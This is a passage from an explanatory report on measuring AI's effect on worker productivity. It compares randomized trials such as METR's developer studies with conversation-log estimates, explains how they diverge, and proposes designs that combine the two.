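A better-known, earlier study of customer support, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, covered about 5,000 agents and found that they resolved about 15% more problems per hour with an assistant from the GPT-3 era. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) cites the working paper's figure of 14%. The company gave agents the tool at different times, and the researchers compared agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Those times weren't assigned by chance, so the study isn't a randomized trial, though people sometimes call it one. The comparison is reasonable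 if the company didn't give the tool first to agents who were about to improve anyway.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

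The researchers measured the change in time:

S = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed − 1

A negative S means AI saved time. S was +19%, so tasks took longer when developers could use AI. In this report's terms, the time savings were −19% and the speedup was 0.84.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the design but not the result, predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

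Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for its output and reviewing it. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean it up. A conversation log would not record any cleanup they did by hand.

The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so using AI couldn't inflate the result by producing more code or splitting one job into several. This is an advantage over trials that count lines of code or completed tasks. But the sample was only sixteen people, and they reported their own times. The difference fell from 34% to 19% after the researchers adjusted for the AI tasks happening to be slightly harder. The developers were also experts working on large projects they knew very well, where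 AI had the least to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later tools.

The finding that developers misjudged their speedup may stay relevant for longer than the slowdown itself. They thought their speedup was 1.25 when it was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. In a 2026 METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. If they overestimated by the same factor, the real speedup would be about 2, but there is no strong reason to expect the same factor because the tools had changed completely by then. Respondents gave much lower estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question.

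### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They used newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February, using phrases such as "a speedup of -18%" for its estimates. The minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

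| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Time savings | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −19% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 18% | 1.22 |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 4% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks AI probably did save time, and more than these estimates show. Its main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, so the trial didn't measure those 90% savings.

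METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the recorded average time without AI was too low. The recorded times were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

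*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much the missing tasks might matter. The overall time saving was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained the most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that their savings were near the top of the observed range, which gave a saving of about 20%.

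TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect, and says the figure isn't a best guess. The figure could still be too low, because developers may withhold tasks outside the observed range, such as a 20-hour task that AI can do in two hours. Reanalysing the submitted tasks can't account for the withheld ones.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more developers to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks. Randomizing AI access by developer instead of by task would also reduce withholding, but developers who like AI would have more reason to refuse to take part, since they might have to do without it entirely.

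### Developers and office workers in large companies

Trials inside companies are usually larger, but they measure what people did less precisely. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines three of them. Microsoft, Accenture and a third company each gave a random subset of developers an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed. The trials date from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were in common use.

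Among 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, and results varied between companies. The estimate is imprecise partly because many developers were slow to start using the assistant. At Microsoft, only 44% of those with access adopted it in the first 29 weeks. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt it and gained more from it.

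Dillon and colleagues studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and meetings. Half of 6,000 workers at 66 companies got access for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. The first version of the paper reports that people who used the tool spent 3 fewer hours a week on email, a 25% reduction. Across everyone given access, the average reduction was 1.4 hours, because many of them didn't use it. A later version counts people as users only if they used the tool in more than half of the weeks, and reports reductions of 3.6 hours for users and 1.3 hours for everyone given access. Only the figure for users depends on how users are defined.

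Workers also finished documents moderately faster, but Dillon and colleagues found no significant change in time spent in meetings. The study measured what people did in Microsoft's applications, so it can't show whether they used the time they saved on email for anything useful.

Usage data without random assignment can give a different impression. Counts (2026), in *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, compared activity in Microsoft 365 before and after people at several large companies adopted AI. Those who used it more than 100 times in 20 weeks performed 21% more actions related to producing content, such as writing in Word, and 7% more related to communication. People may use AI heavily because they have a lot to write, in which case some of the increase would have happened anyway. The number of actions also doesn't measure output, since someone struggling with a badly generated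 draft performs many actions. But Counts found less reading and organising of email, which fits the trial's result.

### Percentages that measure different things

Anthropic estimates from conversation logs that the median time saving per conversation is 84%. It notes that trials have typically found less, and lists results of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and a negative figure. It suggests that the estimates differ because people do further work outside the chat and because the trials tested older models. Both explanations are plausible, but some of the listed figures also don't measure time savings.

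The 26% is an increase in completed tasks, and the 14% is an increase in problems resolved per hour. To convert an increase in output per hour into time savings:

time savings = 1 − 1 / (1 + increase in output)

If people worked the same hours, a 26% increase in output is therefore a 21% time saving, and a 14% increase is a 12% saving. The gap between logs and trials is somewhat wider than Anthropic's list suggests, with a speedup of about 6 times in the logs and 1.26 times for the 26% increase.

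The 56% does refer to time, but on a single artificial task, writing a very basic web server in JavaScript. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work and that AI models had probably seen many examples of it in training. Trials, too, can overstate the benefits of AI if researchers choose tasks that suit it.

### Savings on a task and savings over a week

An office worker who saves 84% of the time on a task hasn't saved 84% of the week. Suppose the work they do with AI would otherwise take a quarter of a 40-hour week, or 10 hours. At a time saving of 37%, the figure from the earlier sensitivity example before allowing for failures, they save 3.7 hours:

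share of the week saved = share of work done with AI × time savings on that work = 0.25 × 37% ≈ 9%

Even the full 84% saving would free only 21% of the week, equivalent to producing about 27% more per hour. Cui and colleagues found almost exactly the same gain for developers. The match is a coincidence, since the tools and people were different, but it shows that a very large saving on some tasks can be consistent with a modest one for the whole job.

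The quarter has to be a share of the time the work would take without AI. If someone now spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week using AI, on tasks that take 84% less time than they would by hand, those tasks would have taken 62.5 hours without it. The baseline in the formula would then be a 92.5-hour week, which nobody would have worked because they would have done less instead.

Time savings measured across a whole job can be very small. Rowe (2025), in the Tech.co article *Study*, reports on a workplace study in which AI chatbots saved people about 3% of their time. If they saved 37% on each task they did with AI, those tasks would have made up only about 8% of their work. The study predates most coding agents, and people now use AI for more of their work.

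Time saved at one stage of a job can also be lost at the next. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but the amount of software they released didn't rise in proportion. Before code is released, someone has to review it and merge it into the project. Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are tasks people have to do because AI isn't good at them. Logs from a coding agent mostly cover the early stages, where the gains are largest.

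### Task choice distorts logs and trials in opposite directions

People use AI for the tasks it does well, and some developers keep those same tasks out of trials. As a result, logs and trials can produce very different numbers even if every measurement is accurate.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 80% of the time on 40 of them and 10% on the other 60, so it saves 38% of the time across all 100 tasks.

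| Tasks included | Time savings |
|---|---|
| Log containing only the 40 tasks that suit AI | 80% |
| All 100 tasks | 38% |
| Trial missing half of the 40 | 27.5% |
| Trial missing all of the 40 | 10% |

Logs and trials also differ in whether they include work that people take on only because AI makes it cheap. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes three measures of how much AI increases productivity, which it calls uplift. "Old tasks" are the ones people would do without AI, and "new tasks" are the ones they do once they have it. *Task Substitution and Uplift* argues that one should expect:

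uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In the earlier example, a researcher who codes four times as fast but still has meetings gets a speedup of 1.6 on old tasks and 2.5 on new tasks, while the value of their work doubles. Trials with set tasks usually come closer to measuring the speedup on old tasks, and logs the speedup on new tasks, so the increase in value is probably between the two estimates. Logs also leave out most of the work people do without AI, which raises their estimates further.

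| | Conversation logs | Randomized trials |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People who chose to use one company's AI | People or companies that agreed to take part |
| Tasks | Whatever users brought to AI | Tasks that researchers set or participants submitted, or a whole job |
| Comparison | A model's guess at the time without AI | Similar tasks or people without the tool |
| Outcome | Judged success and estimated time | Recorded time, output, quality or ratings |
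| What is missing | Work outside the chat and tasks people never bring | Withheld tasks, people who refuse, and newer tools |
| Likely bias in time savings | Upwards | Downwards if people withhold tasks that suit AI, upwards if researchers choose them |

A trial can also understate the effect of AI if people in the comparison group use it anyway. In METR's 2025 trial this was rare, with three cases in 54 screen recordings. It would be harder to prevent in a company where everyone has a chatbot on their phone.

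### What each is good for

METR's 2025 trial shows why randomized trials are worth running. Developers, economists and machine learning researchers all thought AI was saving time, but it was slowing the developers down. A model grader that reads transcripts has less information than the developers had, and its training data about such tasks consists largely of what people write. Without the comparison group, there would have been little reason to doubt an estimate that AI saved time.

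But the tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown no longer describes current AI. Large field trials are slow. A consulting firm began one in July 2026, in which staff can build and train their own AI coworkers, and *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026) lists its end date as July 2027. Trials with set tasks can be much faster. Bennett (2026) registered a one-day trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, at a company's offices in India. Developers work on two blocks of seven programming tasks with different levels of AI, and the models also attempt every task alone. Researchers could repeat a trial like this whenever a better model comes out, although a day of set tasks won't show how people reorganise their work around AI.

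Logs are far better than trials at covering many kinds of work and keeping up with new models. A trial might test three tasks, while Anthropic can use logs to compare thousands, from planning lessons to checking medical images. To track a recent trend in OpenAI's Codex project, Epoch AI had three models estimate how long 7,524 pull requests, up to June 2026, would have taken without AI. By these estimates, the share of working days on which a core contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The three models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, but for a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The rise is therefore more trustworthy than the number of hours, but the study doesn't establish how much of it AI caused.

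Researchers can reasonably use trials to measure how large the effect is and logs to estimate which tasks probably have larger or smaller effects. This works only if the log estimates rank tasks correctly, which researchers can test by running trials on a few tasks from the top and bottom of the ranking.

### Designs that use both

Researchers can randomize access to an assistant and keep the logs, as Alibaba's trial did. The comparison group showed how much the assistant helped, and the chat logs showed how agents used it and how customers responded. Microsoft's Copilot trial combined randomized access with records of activity in its applications. OpenAI and MIT used both random assignment and automated graders in their trial of emotional use.

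An AI company could also randomly assign users to an old or a new model, as Cursor does with versions of its agent. The two groups would start with the same mix of tasks, which avoids much of the problem that people bring harder work to better models. If users of the new model then attempted harder tasks, that would be an effect of the model, so researchers would have to compare everything each group got done, not just success rates.

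Random encouragement also lets everyone keep using AI, which helps when people refuse to give it up. A company could offer a free training session to a random half of its customers' employees, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose 60% of the first group use AI for their reports, compared with 50% of the second, and the first group spends an average of 0.3 fewer hours a week on reports. If the session affects report-writing only by getting people to use AI, the average saving for those it persuaded is 0.3 / 0.10 = 3 hours a week. Dividing by 0.10 also multiplies the random error by ten, so the company would need a very large sample. The experiment also wouldn't measure the saving for enthusiasts, who use AI with or without a training session.

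Comparisons around the release of a new tool don't need random assignment, which makes them easier to run but less reliable. A study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, as summarised by Plushcap, found that organisations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor introduced its agent. Microsoft's researchers made a similar comparison when the company gave engineers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used engineers who never tried either tool to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the tools. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study.

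As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect (an estimated change of −1.1%). That makes it less likely that adopters were already pulling ahead, but it can't rule out that some engineers tried the tools in January because they were about to start a project with a lot of coding. The engineers also already had other AI tools, so the 24% is the benefit of adding a coding agent, not of AI as a whole.

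The same engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days. This comparison removes stable differences between people, but engineers who have more coding to do in a given week also have more reason to use a coding agent and more pull requests to merge, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association. They also found a larger increase for Copilot CLI (25%) than for Claude Code (11%). This ranking needs an independent check because different divisions had access to each tool and the researchers work for the company that owns Copilot CLI.

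The most useful way to combine trials and logs would be to test the log method directly in a trial like METR's. Researchers would save the transcripts from tasks where developers used AI, and a model grader would use only those transcripts to estimate the time saved. Because chance would decide which tasks got AI, the average time recorded for tasks without AI would show roughly how long the AI tasks would have taken without it.

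| | Trial | Log estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without AI | 120 min | 240 min |
| Average time with AI | 100 min | 40 min |
| Time savings | 17% | 83% |

In this invented example, the log method is badly wrong because of the two errors shown in the table. The grader's estimate of the time without AI was twice the actual time, and it missed 60% of the time developers spent with AI. Researchers could correct the two errors separately, unless they found that the grader's errors varied too much between tasks. They would also have to include tasks where developers could use AI but didn't, since the trial's result covers those too. In METR's 2025 trial, developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed.

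In February 2026, METR listed comparing its transcript method's estimates with a trial's measured effect on the same tasks as future work. Its later pilot with Anthropic checked Claude's estimates of how long tasks take, but not the estimated effect of AI. As of early December 2026, neither organisation had published such a comparison. It would calibrate the grader only on tasks that developers were willing to do without AI, and the grader's errors may be largest on the 20-hour tasks that developers withhold from trials.
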